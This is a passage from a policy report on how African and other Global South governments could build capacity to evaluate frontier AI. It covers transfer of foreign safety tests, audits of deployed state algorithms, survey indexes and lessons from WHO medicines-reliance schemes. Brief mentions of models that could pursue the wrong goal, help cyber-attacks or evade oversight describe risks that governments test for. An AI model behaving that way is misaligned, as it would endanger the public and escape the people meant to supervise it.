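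Under the 5 per cent rule, the threshold would be $6.5 billion for Kenya and $180 billion for Britain. A developer that prepares only for losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars might therefore ignore a disaster that would ruin Kenya. The comparison with reserves is rough, because countries do not pay for all damage in foreign currency. The example concerns which harms count as severe. Test results can still transfer between countries, because a model that can break into a bank's software in a London laboratory can break into the same software in Nairobi.

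The evidence on health care is more directly relevant to testing. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Ireri and colleagues cite figures showing that only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal care.

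A medical model could pass its developer's test and still be unsafe in a particular clinic. If the test assumed that a doctor would check the model's advice, a clinic with one overworked nurse may have nobody with time to do so, and the same number of errors could harm more patients. A power cut could also shut the system down after staff have come to depend on it.

Ireri and colleagues do not show this happening. They rely on statistics about infrastructure, on research warning that medical AI trained on one population may fail in another, and on an analogy with the global campaign to eradicate malaria that began in 1955. That campaign used much the same methods everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where public health systems were weak. Researchers could get stronger evidence by testing the same medical model in both a well-staffed hospital and a clinic like those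 in the new programme.

The multilingual test offers more direct evidence that tests can fail to transfer between countries, though the example comes from a rich country. One prompt tested whether models would help users violate the copyright of T.S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land". The Canadian annotators pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the supposed violation would have been legal there. Errors can also be dangerous, as when machines mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides, which the UN's scientific panel on AI has reported, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*.

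But much of what foreign institutes learn does apply in Africa. Ireri and colleagues found no distinctly African way for a model to pursue the wrong goal. Developers' training methods are the same everywhere, so a tendency that British testers discover could appear in Lagos too, although local languages or conditions might trigger it more often. African evaluators therefore have little reason to repeat every foreign test. They can add most by testing safeguards in African languages and examining how models work in African clinics, banks and ministries.

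### The systems that safety institutes do not check

A model that passes every safety test can still do harm when a ministry uses it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) criticises the safety institutes for focusing on frontier models and leaving out systems already in use. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits or assessments of deployed systems in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

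Galdon Clavell's organisation, Eticas, audited a Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children for risk. The model's headline accuracy score, which measures how well it ranks children by risk, was 0.94 out of 1. But at the threshold that triggered alerts, it missed roughly one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. No safety institute would have found this problem by testing frontier models. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it.

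In criticising the institutes, Galdon Clavell and Magaard mistakenly treat the International AI Safety Report as the network's first report, and cite its lack of plans for evaluation in the Global South as evidence of the network's priorities. That report is a separate review of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) describes a discussion of its 2026 edition by policymakers and academics at Daystar University in Kenya in September. The network's own joint tests covered privacy and fraud, and included Kiswahili. The broader point about deployed systems still stands, because those tests did not examine any system that a government was using.

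A safety institute has good reasons to keep a narrow mandate. Testing frontier models requires specialised skills, secure facilities and the trust of developers, while auditing a welfare system requires the ministry's records and people who understand the benefit rules. Few specialists could do both jobs well. Ireri and colleagues likewise exclude slow harms from their definition of severe risk, both because those harms need different methods and to concentrate resources where the danger is greatest.

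Galdon Clavell and Magaard could reply that rich countries can keep their institutes narrow because other bodies examine deployed systems, while in much of the Global South nobody does. This is a strong argument for funding audits, but not for having safety institutes do them. Their remedy, which does not depend on the institutes, is for development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of paying for AI systems. This rule would probably bring Eticas work, but it would also give governments evidence that few of them now have.

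### A national institute, a shared one or local auditors

African governments could build this capacity in a national institute, share one with their neighbours, or rely on local auditors. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa about the obstacles to checking AI systems. They lacked time, trained people and computing power. Access to closed models could also cost thousands of dollars. Dias recommends that developing countries use their own risk assessments to decide what to test, and that they pool resources.

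A national institute is the best place to handle secrets, because it can receive a developer's confidential warning or examine flaws in the country's identity system without showing them to foreigners. But many countries would be starting almost from nothing. *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (Research ICT Africa, 2025) describes a study in which only 26.8 per cent of the states measured had any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

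A regional institute could share computers and specialists, and negotiate with developers on behalf of many governments at once. It would also suit work on languages spoken in several countries, such as Kiswahili. Segun, Adams and colleagues proposed an African AI safety institute in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. The University of Cape Town's African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, where several of Ireri's co-authors work, could be a starting point. However, governments would hesitate to show their neighbours the weaknesses in their payment systems, and would have to agree on who pays and who is told first about a danger.

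Local auditors can begin sooner and know the local setting. Dias gives the example of a widely used bias test that does not cover caste. To adapt it for India, evaluators had to check and rewrite the questions, have people confirm that they made sense there, translate them into seven languages, check the translations and develop new ways to score the answers. A foreign team would have struggled to do this alone.

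Audits and tests of deployed systems can also require few resources. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used high-end chips for only about 20 hours in a study of speech recognition, according to Adan and colleagues. Eticas has used small teams and modest budgets to assess 13 systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, including a chatbot that helps Kenyans find government services. There is also local interest in testing. A challenge described in GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* drew 320 participants, whose work produced 4,216 verified safety tests. However, African evaluators do not always start from local concerns. *AfriGuard (2026)* sorts harms for tests in African languages into ten categories, drawing on the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as on African experts.

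Local auditors are weakest when they depend on the organisations they examine. The African research community Masakhane tested OpenAI models partly with free credits that OpenAI could withdraw. A ministry that pays for an audit can keep a bad result secret unless the contract requires publication. Auditors also cannot order anyone to fix a fault, and a developer would be unlikely to trust a small private firm with details of a dangerous new capability.

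For most African countries, a shared institute for testing frontier models makes more sense than 55 separate ones, provided each government keeps a few officials who can receive its warnings. Local auditors could then concentrate on systems in use, and regulators or funders could require them to publish their findings. Kenya already has people with experience of the network's tests, so it could take on more testing without waiting for a regional body. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a joint test. Kenya could start by running its own ten fraud tasks in Kiswahili and scoring the results itself.

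## Programmes that build regulatory capacity and surveys that measure it

Kenya's evaluators are gaining experience by writing and scoring tests. Other governments rely more on reports, conferences and training courses, many from abroad. A ministry or funder choosing among these options needs to know what a country lacks and whether the help works. Surveys of AI governance mostly count laws, agencies and programmes, so they are better at identifying gaps than at showing whether those gaps have closed.

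### What a 24-country survey counts

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) grades 24 countries on 22 indicators of how prepared they are for frontier AI risks. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Its researchers used public documents available up to 31 August 2026 to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, and these answers determine a grade for each indicator, from S (the highest) to D. Countries with an S or an A have what the researchers call "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows the share of countries that reached this level on seven of the indicators, and roughly what an A requires.

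| Indicator | Share with S or A | What a country needs for an A |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds | National AI standards, a seat on the international standards committee, and a plan, certification scheme or recent update |
| Monitoring risks | About two-thirds | A responsible body, a risk report, and either regular reports or public warnings |
| Responding to incidents | About 40% | An emergency plan that covers AI, arrangements for coordination or review, and an exercise or real response |
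| Red-teaming and testing whole systems | Under 40% | Published tests of whole systems, with either red-team results or official rules and guidance on testing |
| Notifying other countries of risks | Under 30% | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and a sharing agreement or joint warning |
| Receiving incident reports | About a quarter | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a published case |
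| Controlling deployment | About a fifth | A way to suspend a system, a case of having restricted one, and either prior approval or required safeguards with published tests |

About two-thirds of the countries have an official body that monitors AI risks, but only about a quarter have a proven way to receive incident reports. Many monitoring bodies therefore probably depend on what developers, journalists and foreign institutes publish. CERT-In did so when it warned Indian organisations about Mythos without access to the model. Such a warning counts towards a good grade for monitoring.

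The figure for notifying other countries may be too low, because a country can agree to share information about AI risks, issue joint warnings with its neighbours and still get only a B if it has not taken part in a multinational exercise. More than 30 per cent of the countries may therefore be able to pass on a warning, including some that have never practised it. A country can get even an S for incident reporting without requiring anyone to report near misses.

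The survey also leaves out some powers that proved useful in 2026, because the researchers counted a rule only if it specifically addressed or mentioned AI. The general regulation that Indonesia used to block Grok probably does not qualify. A government that deals with AI through older laws can therefore look less prepared than one with a new AI law it has never enforced.

However, the safety commitments, transparency reports and test results that a developer publishes can improve its home country's grades. The United States can therefore do well on red-teaming because of what Anthropic and OpenAI publish, regardless of what American officials know. None of the 130 questions covers whether a government has received a foreign developer's model to test before release, as Britain had, unlike its neighbours, when Mythos appeared.

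### Income and hosting a developer

The study compared countries by World Bank income category. The 13 high-income countries were better prepared overall, with stronger rules, safety research, evaluation and specialised bodies. The eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer countries had similar overall levels of preparedness, well below the high-income group. The upper-middle-income group was weaker on accountability and international cooperation, and the poorest group was weaker on testing and accountability.

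The result for the poorest group is based on three countries: India, Egypt and Ethiopia. For a topic with four indicators, the researchers made only twelve judgements about this group, so changing one would move its result by eight percentage points. India also has a large software industry and an AI safety institute, which makes it a poor guide to most countries at its income level. Kenya and Nigeria are not in the sample. The researchers say that their findings should not be extended directly to other countries, and that a lack of public evidence does not prove that an arrangement is missing.

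Income is also a poor guide to whether a country hosts a frontier developer. The United States is in the high-income group, while China is in the upper-middle-income group with Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Sorting the countries by whether they host a frontier developer would compare the United States and China with 22 others, so an unusual result for either of the two could change the overall finding.

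The published totals show that wealth alone does not produce stable arrangements for notifying others or for reporting incidents, but they do not show whether hosting a frontier developer does. If fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries have stable notification arrangements, at most seven do. Even if all seven were rich countries without a frontier developer, five of the 12 such countries in the sample would still lack these arrangements. The same calculation applies to incident reporting.

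The survey's writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions, though one of the project's three leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at the University of Cambridge. Contributors from elsewhere included Smart Africa and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. The survey grades countries against public criteria and does not rank them. But some of the criteria reward registration schemes and prior approval, which suit a country that regulates through central permissions better than one that relies on courts or general consumer law.

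### Seven indexes that disagree

Funders might reach different conclusions about which countries need help depending on which index they consult. Levy Yeyati's *Are we ready for AI?* (2025) compared seven indexes of countries' readiness for AI. For five of them, the average correlation between pairs was 0.47, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they agree perfectly. Adding two newer indexes, on AI governance and responsible AI, reduced the average to 0.33. The Inter-American Development Bank's version, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), gives the same range of 0.33 to 0.47.

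The correlations behind these averages vary widely between pairs of indexes. Oxford Insights' index, which measures whether a government could use AI in public services, correlates strongly with the International Monetary Fund's index of how well a country could adapt to AI (0.93). Tortoise Media's index of commercial AI capacity has almost no correlation with the OECD's index of digital development (0.05), which is not specifically about AI. Stanford's measure of research and industry correlates negatively with the Global Index on Responsible AI (−0.44).

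Differences in purpose do not fully explain why the indexes disagree. Six of them measure innovation and research, and even these measures had an average correlation of only 0.58. Levy Yeyati points to differences in data, dates and the countries covered. Coverage may matter a great deal, because Stanford's index has 36 countries, most of them probably strong in AI, and scores tend to correlate less within a group of similar countries than across the whole world.

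India's position varies by 61 places across the seven indexes, China's by 31 and the United States' by four. These ranges somewhat exaggerate the differences between the indexes, because some rank many more countries than others. A country that came 10th out of 36 on one index and 50th out of 183 on another would be just inside the top 30 per cent on both, despite a difference of 40 places.

The link between income and readiness also varies between indexes. For the measures of innovation and research, the correlation with national income ranges from 0.01 in Stanford's index to 0.70 in the IMF's. It is 0.59 or higher in three of the six indexes, so Levy Yeyati's description of the relationship as mostly weak does not fit those three.

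The indexes affect spending as well as reputations. Levy Yeyati warns that governments may "invest for the index" by publishing strategies or founding showcase institutions that raise their score but improve little else. A ministry that wants earlier warning of dangerous models could use a simpler measure, such as the number of days between a developer's announcement and the first advice to the country's power companies that reflects local systems. None of the seven indexes is designed to measure this delay.

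### Differences within the Global South

Cai and Guan (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, argue in *The Differentiated Global South* that developing countries differ too much to share one approach to AI governance. They sort countries by capability (infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions) and by what their governments want, inferred from strategies, draft laws, budgets and patterns of international cooperation. They treat capability as the main explanation because it limits which policies a government can carry out.

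In one typology, the first group of countries puts development first and includes most African Union members. ASEAN exemplifies countries that balance different sets of rules. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia try to shape their own technology and rules. Pacific and Caribbean island states mostly work within frameworks that international or regional bodies have set up.

The typology fits India's behaviour in 2026, when officials sought both access to Mythos and local hosting of Anthropic's models. It works less well when its example is a whole region. ASEAN includes Singapore, which has led joint tests of frontier models, and Laos, which has no comparable record. Kenya and Nigeria belong to the African Union but were drafting demanding rules for AI providers. A funder could use the types to decide what to ask a government, but would still need to examine the individual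 country.

These types of country may also need different kinds of help. An island state with only a few technology officials may gain most from a regional office that receives warnings and translates them into advice. India already has agencies that can act on a warning, so earlier access to models would help it more than another introductory course. Cai and Guan similarly write that inclusive governance depends on "not seats at the table but capability provision", meaning that officials should be able to evaluate models, regulate purchases, build datasets and get computing power. They recommend an international fund for this purpose and gradual steps for the least equipped countries.

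### Reports and meetings open to every government

The International AI Safety Report is public and draws on an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. It can help an official understand how a model might assist a cyber-attack or evade oversight, and how strong the evidence is. But it can review only what others have already made public.

The 2026 edition appeared in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so officials could not have learned about that model from it. Readers may also take time to absorb it; the discussion at Kenya's Daystar University came seven months after publication. These delays do little harm when the subject is a slow trend, such as the spread of AI companions, but they matter more for a cyber capability that attackers may have within months.

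In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly agreed the terms for a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments, both of which have since been set up. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and review existing research. According to the World Internet Conference, it released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The forum, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open to all UN members and first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

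The panel can raise harms that safety institutes rarely test for, such as dangerous mistranslations, which matter most to people whose languages AI handles badly. Its report came out 85 days after the Mythos announcement, and delegates had five days, including a weekend, to read it before the Dialogue began. A large foreign ministry could give it to several specialists, while a small mission in Geneva might have one diplomat covering AI along with trade and health.

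The Dialogue lets governments of countries with no frontier AI developer put questions to governments of countries that have one. It is a general meeting, unlike the Financial Stability Board's planned briefing on Mythos, and it does not require American or Chinese officials to reveal what their developers have told them. Delegates may benefit more from finding the right person to call in an emergency than from the speeches.

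Money for building capacity is less certain. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on capacity building in July 2024, and the Secretary-General then reported on voluntary ways to finance it, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Voluntary funding can pay for a workshop or laptops, but a ministry may hesitate to hire permanent staff if a donor could stop paying the following year.

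### What China and the United States offer

China's largest new initiative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that will be headquartered in Shanghai. The Chinese government proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds that ten of the signatories were African and twelve Asian. It also names Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, but not the United States or any member of the European Union.

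By November the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The Chinese foreign ministry said it would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. It also spoke of getting the organisation running, so results for regulators are still some way off.

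RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services and the promotion of safe, ethical AI among the organisation's goals. The goals reported so far do not include warning members about dangerous models or letting them test those models before release. Access after release is less of a problem for many Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights. Members would gain more from training in how to test those models and from rented computers to run them on. They could then apply the same skills to other countries' open-weight models.

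Early warnings would be harder to arrange. A Chinese developer would have to tell the organisation about a dangerous ability before releasing the model, and the organisation would have to pass the warning on to 38 governments without a leak. Both the developer and the Chinese government might prefer to fix their own systems first, as American officials did in June. Members who want such warnings have the most influence now, while the organisation is still deciding how it will work.

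Fudan University's AI governance centre also takes part in a Global AI Capacity Development Network. Representatives of several member institutions discussed capacity building at a Shanghai forum in July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026). Such a network could connect officials with university specialists they would otherwise struggle to find, but a round-table discussion is at most a first step towards that.

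The United States has put more emphasis on sales. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete AI packages, from chips and models to finished applications. A buyer's engineers would learn to run the system, and the supplier would give its regulators whatever information the contract requires. A government could therefore use the contract to get information it has no legal power to demand. It could ask for test results in local languages, prompt notice of serious incidents and a named contact at the developer. A small country might have to buy jointly with its neighbours to get these terms.

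These contracts would not protect a buyer from another American export order like the one in June 2026. Cai and Guan recommend clauses that prevent lock-in to one supplier. Such clauses are equally useful for Chinese and American packages, since both make it easier to buy the next product from the same country.

Smaller organisations train officials directly. Okolo and Raji give AI Safety Asia as an example. Such a group can adapt a course to local law and answer a particular ministry's questions, but its teachers usually won't learn about an unreleased model any earlier than the officials they teach.

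### Do trained officials regulate better?

The World Internet Conference's researchers asked whether each country trains its civil servants in AI. An afternoon webinar or a year of supervised testing could each count as a "yes". On the separate indicator for capacity building, countries get an A only if they run or fund programmes for other countries. A government whose officials had all received excellent training abroad could therefore score no higher than a B on that basis. The researchers suggest judging programmes by whether people keep using and updating the tools they receive, which would be a better test than the one in their survey.

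Similar scoring has a longer history in cybersecurity. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) reports that governments and their partners have used one model of national cybersecurity capacity more than 120 times in over 85 countries. Such scores influence how donors spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Assessors gather officials, companies and civil society groups in workshops and grade the country's institutions. A country can get credit for a public awareness campaign, for example, without showing how many people it reached or whether they understood it.

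Albayaydh and Flechais argue that a country can score well in an assessment and still protect people poorly. Jordan has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, but a domestic worker in Amman may not know that the living-room camera is sending video to someone's phone, or where to complain. They found similar problems in independent studies from Kenya and China. They drew on earlier fieldwork and their own experience of running assessments, and checked their argument against 15 published country reports. Their evidence concerns privacy at home and does not show that training in frontier AI fails, but it gives donors a reason to check what happens after institutions are set up.

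A survey in five African countries suggests that many of the people who might one day carry out national AI policies know little about them. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Aryee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) reports 156 responses from students, university staff and other workers. About half (49 per cent) said they were not familiar with AI policies and regulations. Asked whether their country had a national AI policy or strategy, 69 per cent were unsure and only 14 per cent said it did. Yet about 84 per cent of the respondents were in Ghana, Rwanda, Kenya or Zambia, all of which had a strategy or draft policy by July 2025, according to Okolo and Raji.

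The survey's sample does not represent Africa well. Ghana supplied 57.8 per cent of the responses, while Kenya and Zambia together supplied about 9 per cent. The researchers recruited people through university networks, and the largest age group was 18 to 24. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the work. The survey measured awareness rather than regulatory skill, so an official who had never heard of the national strategy might still handle an incident well. Nearly half of the respondents did not know about the AI programmes and forums already available to them, which is a practical problem for anyone offering training.

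Neither this survey nor the 24-country one tests whether trained officials make better decisions than untrained ones. Attendance figures would not show this either, because the officials who sign up for a course may already be the most capable in their ministry.

A drill could provide better evidence. Organisers could send each participating government a realistic but fictional warning that a new model can break into a common type of power-grid software. They would record how long the warning took to reach the electricity company, whether the advice was correct and whether anyone told neighbouring countries. Half the governments, chosen at random, would then receive training, and a second drill with a different scenario would show whether they had improved more than the rest. The other half could take the course afterwards.

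Public health agencies already run exercises on this scale. In April 2026 the World Health Organization held a multinational simulation called Polaris II to test how countries share information and move staff in an emergency. An AI version would need no access to a frontier model and little computing power. The main difficulty would be political, because a government might not want donors or neighbours to see a poor result. Organisers could publish only the average for each group and send each government its own score privately.

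## How medicines regulators rely on foreign assessments

Nobody has yet run such a drill for AI, but medicines regulators have shared their work since 2013 and recorded some of the results. Many of them are in a similar position to a country that only uses frontier AI. *Registration and local production of essential medicines in Uganda* found that 96 per cent of the 3,130 products on Uganda's register in 2012 came from abroad. Uganda's regulator could not repeat the laboratory work and clinical trials behind each product. Regulators in this position often base their own decisions on another regulator's assessment, a practice called regulatory reliance.

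### Who assesses a medicine and who decides

The World Health Organization (WHO) organises much of this sharing through its collaborative registration procedure. For some products, WHO's own specialists evaluate the evidence and inspect the factories, a service called prequalification. For others, WHO obtains the assessment from an established regulator, such as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) or Switzerland's Swissmedic.

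*Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* (Roldão Santos, 2025) sets out the steps for the second kind. The company sends each national regulator the same file that the original regulator assessed. If the national regulator agrees to use the procedure, WHO gives its named officials the unredacted assessment and inspection reports through a secure website. The officials also get a summary of the product's quality data, which the original regulator has checked, so that they can confirm it is the same product. The national regulator then has 90 working days to decide.

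The rules for prequalified products are similar. According to *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*, national regulators do not have to carry out a full assessment or inspect the factory themselves. They still decide whether to use the procedure, whether to approve the product and what the local label must say. If the company later changes the product, regulators can also rely on the foreign review of that change.

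By the end of 2025, 69 national regulators and the Caribbean Community had joined the version for prequalified medicines and vaccines, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). The procedure as a whole had led to 1,712 registrations, including 198 in 2025, with each country's approval of a product counted separately.

National regulators have some evidence that they can trust WHO's assessments. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 WHO-prequalified medicines failed quality tests, compared with 29 of 48 that were not prequalified. Companies that apply for prequalification probably already run better factories, so WHO's checks may not explain the whole difference. But a regulator deciding which products to trust mainly needs to know that prequalified ones are usually sound.

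### Approval times before and after

The available figures measure different things, so the table gives the start and end point of each.

| Route | Time measured | Sample and period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reviews in each country | From the first application anywhere to registration in the last of 20 sub-Saharan countries | 205 products that WHO prequalified in 2009–2012 | Typically 4 to 7 years |
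| WHO procedure, using another regulator's assessment | Registration in one country, including time the company takes | Registrations from 2021 to October 2025 | Yearly medians of 76 to 131 working days |
| ZaZiBoNa, a joint review in southern Africa | Time to a joint recommendation | 333 applications by December 2021 | Median of 12 months |

The four-year period reported in *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* includes the original review, often in a rich country, and ends only when the slowest of the 20 countries has registered the product. Subtracting the 2025 median of 111 working days from four years would therefore greatly exaggerate the time the WHO procedure saved.

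A 2022 article that Roldão Santos cites comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Most regulators told its researchers that the procedure cut about 180 days from their usual registration time. This saving is self-reported, and it may partly reflect easier or more urgent cases because companies choose which products to submit.

Regulators also often miss the 90-day deadline. In 2025, they registered 53 per cent of prequalified products on time, down from 69 per cent in 2024. For products that another regulator had assessed, the share rose from 46 to 67 per cent.

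Lenacapavir, a new drug for preventing HIV, shows how much work regulators can save by relying on a foreign assessment. Its maker, Gilead, applied to South Africa in March 2025, while the EMA was still assessing the drug, and South Africa approved it about seven months later, at the end of October. Zambia waited for the EMA's assessment and approved the drug on 4 November, after 12 working days of review. Zimbabwe's review took 18 working days. Zambia therefore finished only days after South Africa with much less work, although few medicines get as much attention as lenacapavir. Gilead applied to eleven African countries through the procedure, and six had approved the drug by the end of the year.

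### Joint reviews in southern Africa

Regulators can also share the work of assessing a medicine instead of using another regulator's finished assessment. In October 2013, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began reviewing applications together and named the project ZaZiBoNa, after the first two letters of each country's name. *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency* explains that regulators in the region had been working alone, with large backlogs, too few specialists and trouble keeping staff.

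All 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community now belong to ZaZiBoNa, a scheme for assessing medicines jointly, but only nine are active members, according to *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*. An active member must be able to assess applications and inspect factories. A company applies to at least two countries and pays each country's fee. Assessors from one country write the first review, and assessors from another check it. Assessors from all the active members then discuss the review and agree on a recommendation and a list of questions for the company. No regional law provides for a common approval, so each country still decides for itself whether to approve the medicine.

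The project's median time of 12 months is much shorter than the time some members' national procedures take, according to *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency*. But the project handles only a small share of registrations. In Zimbabwe, it accounted for 11 per cent in 2017 and 2019 and 4 per cent in 2018, according to *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*. By the end of 2025 the group had recommended 211 products, fewer than the 333 applications it had already assessed by four years earlier. Even allowing for companies that withdrew, the assessors clearly did not approve everything.

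The joint reviews also trained Zimbabwe's assessors, particularly in judging active ingredients and biological medicines. Zimbabwean staff gained more experience by taking part in WHO's assessments and inspections, according to *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions*. Kenya's evaluators have not yet had the chance to lead a joint AI test the way ZaZiBoNa's active members lead reviews.

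### How WHO grades regulators

WHO grades national regulators on maturity levels from 1 to 4. *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health* describes a level 1 regulator as having no formal approach and a level 2 regulator as reacting to problems with only parts of a system in place. A level 3 regulator has a stable system that performs most core functions well, and a level 4 regulator also keeps improving its system. The assessment covers nine functions, including inspections, laboratory testing and monitoring of side effects, and uses more than 268 detailed indicators.

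In April 2022, 98 countries were at level 1, 40 at level 2 and 56 at level 3 or 4. By December 2025, WHO counted 62 countries in the top group, 19 of which it had graded at level 3 or 4 with its benchmarking tool. Most of the others qualified because WHO lists their regulators, in some cases provisionally, as ones other countries can rely on. Kazakhstan reached level 3 in April 2026 (WHO, 2026), and Mozambique did in August. If no country has dropped out, the total is now at least 64 of WHO's 194 member states.

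Mozambique is the tenth African country to reach level 3, according to WebWire's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*. Progress has been slow. WHO's African Region, which excludes Egypt and several other African countries, had two regulators at level 3 in 2018 and seven by mid-2025 (WHO Regional Office for Africa, 2025).

WHO sends trained assessors to grade each regulator, rather than relying on public documents alone as the World Internet Conference did when it compared countries' AI preparedness. It also helps each regulator plan how to fix its weaknesses and checks again later. Since 2026 an independent group has also reviewed whether the findings justify a grade. South Africa had to pass a further assessment to keep its level 3 status for vaccines.

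A regulator does not need a high maturity rating from the World Health Organization to use another regulator's assessment. Zambia is not among the ten African countries rated at level 3, yet it approved lenacapavir in 12 working days by relying on a foreign assessment. Reading a good assessment takes fewer people and less equipment than producing one, and the same would be true for a government that used another country's AI tests instead of running its own.

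### What AI lacks

A company normally has to register a medicine in each country before selling it there, but an AI developer can usually enter a new country by accepting customers there, and the national regulator may receive nothing to review. A law could require developers to file a report first, perhaps a copy of the one they send to the European Union, though a small country might struggle to enforce that law.

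Medicine makers also have a commercial reason to seek WHO's approval. The Global Fund, UNICEF and other international buyers spend billions of dollars a year on medical products and use WHO's assessments to decide what to buy. No buyer has a comparable role in AI. Development banks could fill that role without a treaty by funding only independently evaluated systems, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose.

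An AI product is harder to keep unchanged than a diagnostic test. *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* lists what must stay the same for a country to rely on WHO's assessment of a test, including its design, factory, component suppliers and instructions for use. A developer can change a closed model or its safeguards overnight without users noticing, and a new version can be much more capable, as with Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

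A law could require developers to number each version, report important changes and keep the assessed version available. Regulators would then need a quick way to review those changes, like the one in WHO's procedure for medicines. The assessed version is easier to identify with open-weight models, because an official can compare a downloaded file's digital fingerprint with that of the file the testers used. But anyone can retrain an open-weight model or remove its safeguards, so the assessment would cover only the original.

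Medicines also have many more trusted assessors than frontier AI. WHO lists 41 regulators in 38 countries, so a country cut off by one could often turn to another. In frontier AI, even the British institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Governments could agree by treaty to have certain institutes test models for other countries and share the results. The treaty would also have to guarantee access to the models, so it would do little without the United States. Even then, the institutes would need stable funding. WHO's medicines department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025 amid cuts to international aid.

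Sharing confidential reports is riskier for AI than for medicines. A leaked, unredacted report on a medicine may expose the manufacturer's trade secrets, but a leaked report on a model's cyber tests could show criminals how to break into a bank. Sending such a report to 69 governments would be unsafe even under a treaty that punished leaks. The testers could leave out the method of attack and state only what the model can do, which types of system are vulnerable and what to repair first. A central bank could act on this information, though its own specialists could not check the finding.

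Finally, regulators assess whether a medicine is safe and effective for a stated use, which is a fairly narrow question. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses. A government could not tell from the British tests of Mythos's attack skills whether its hospitals should use the model. Officials could more reasonably rely on a foreign assessment of a chatbot for sorting patients in clinics, because the chatbot has a definite purpose and they can compare local conditions with those in the original test.

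The WHO procedure would also be too slow for cyber risks. Its ninety working days amount to more than four months, and open-weight models may have caught up with the model under review by then. A medicine normally stays off the market while the regulator reads its file, but attackers would not wait for the review of an AI model to finish. Governments would therefore need a brief warning within days and the full assessment later.

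### Does reliance hide local harms?

A regulator that depends on foreign assessments may miss problems that occur only in its own country. Foreign assessors cannot see how shops there store a medicine or whether someone is selling a fake version. If the regulator rarely examines products itself, its staff may also lose the skill to recognise a bad one.

In The Gambia in 2022, dozens of children died of kidney failure after taking imported cough syrups contaminated with the toxic chemicals diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol. The country had no laboratory that could test the syrups. The syrups had not gone through the WHO procedure, so formal reliance did not cause these deaths, but the case shows the danger of trusting foreign checks without being able to do any at home. In 2025, WHO trained regulators to detect both chemicals.

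Other African countries also have weak systems for noticing harm. WHO's African Region has about 15 per cent of the world's people, but it accounted for under 3 per cent of the side-effect reports that countries sent to WHO's global database in 2025 (82,059 of 3.2 million). Some of the difference is because people there take fewer medicines than people in rich countries, but many harms probably go unrecorded. These figures do not show that relying on foreign assessments made reporting worse, and Zimbabwe's experience suggests that a regulator can gain skill from shared assessments if its own staff take part in them.

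Reliance can also leave staff more time to inspect pharmacies and follow up on side effects, but a ministry might cut their jobs instead. In WHO's *79th World Health Assembly adopts resolution to strengthen pharmacovigilance* (2026), member states called for better monitoring of medicines already in use and for more trained staff.

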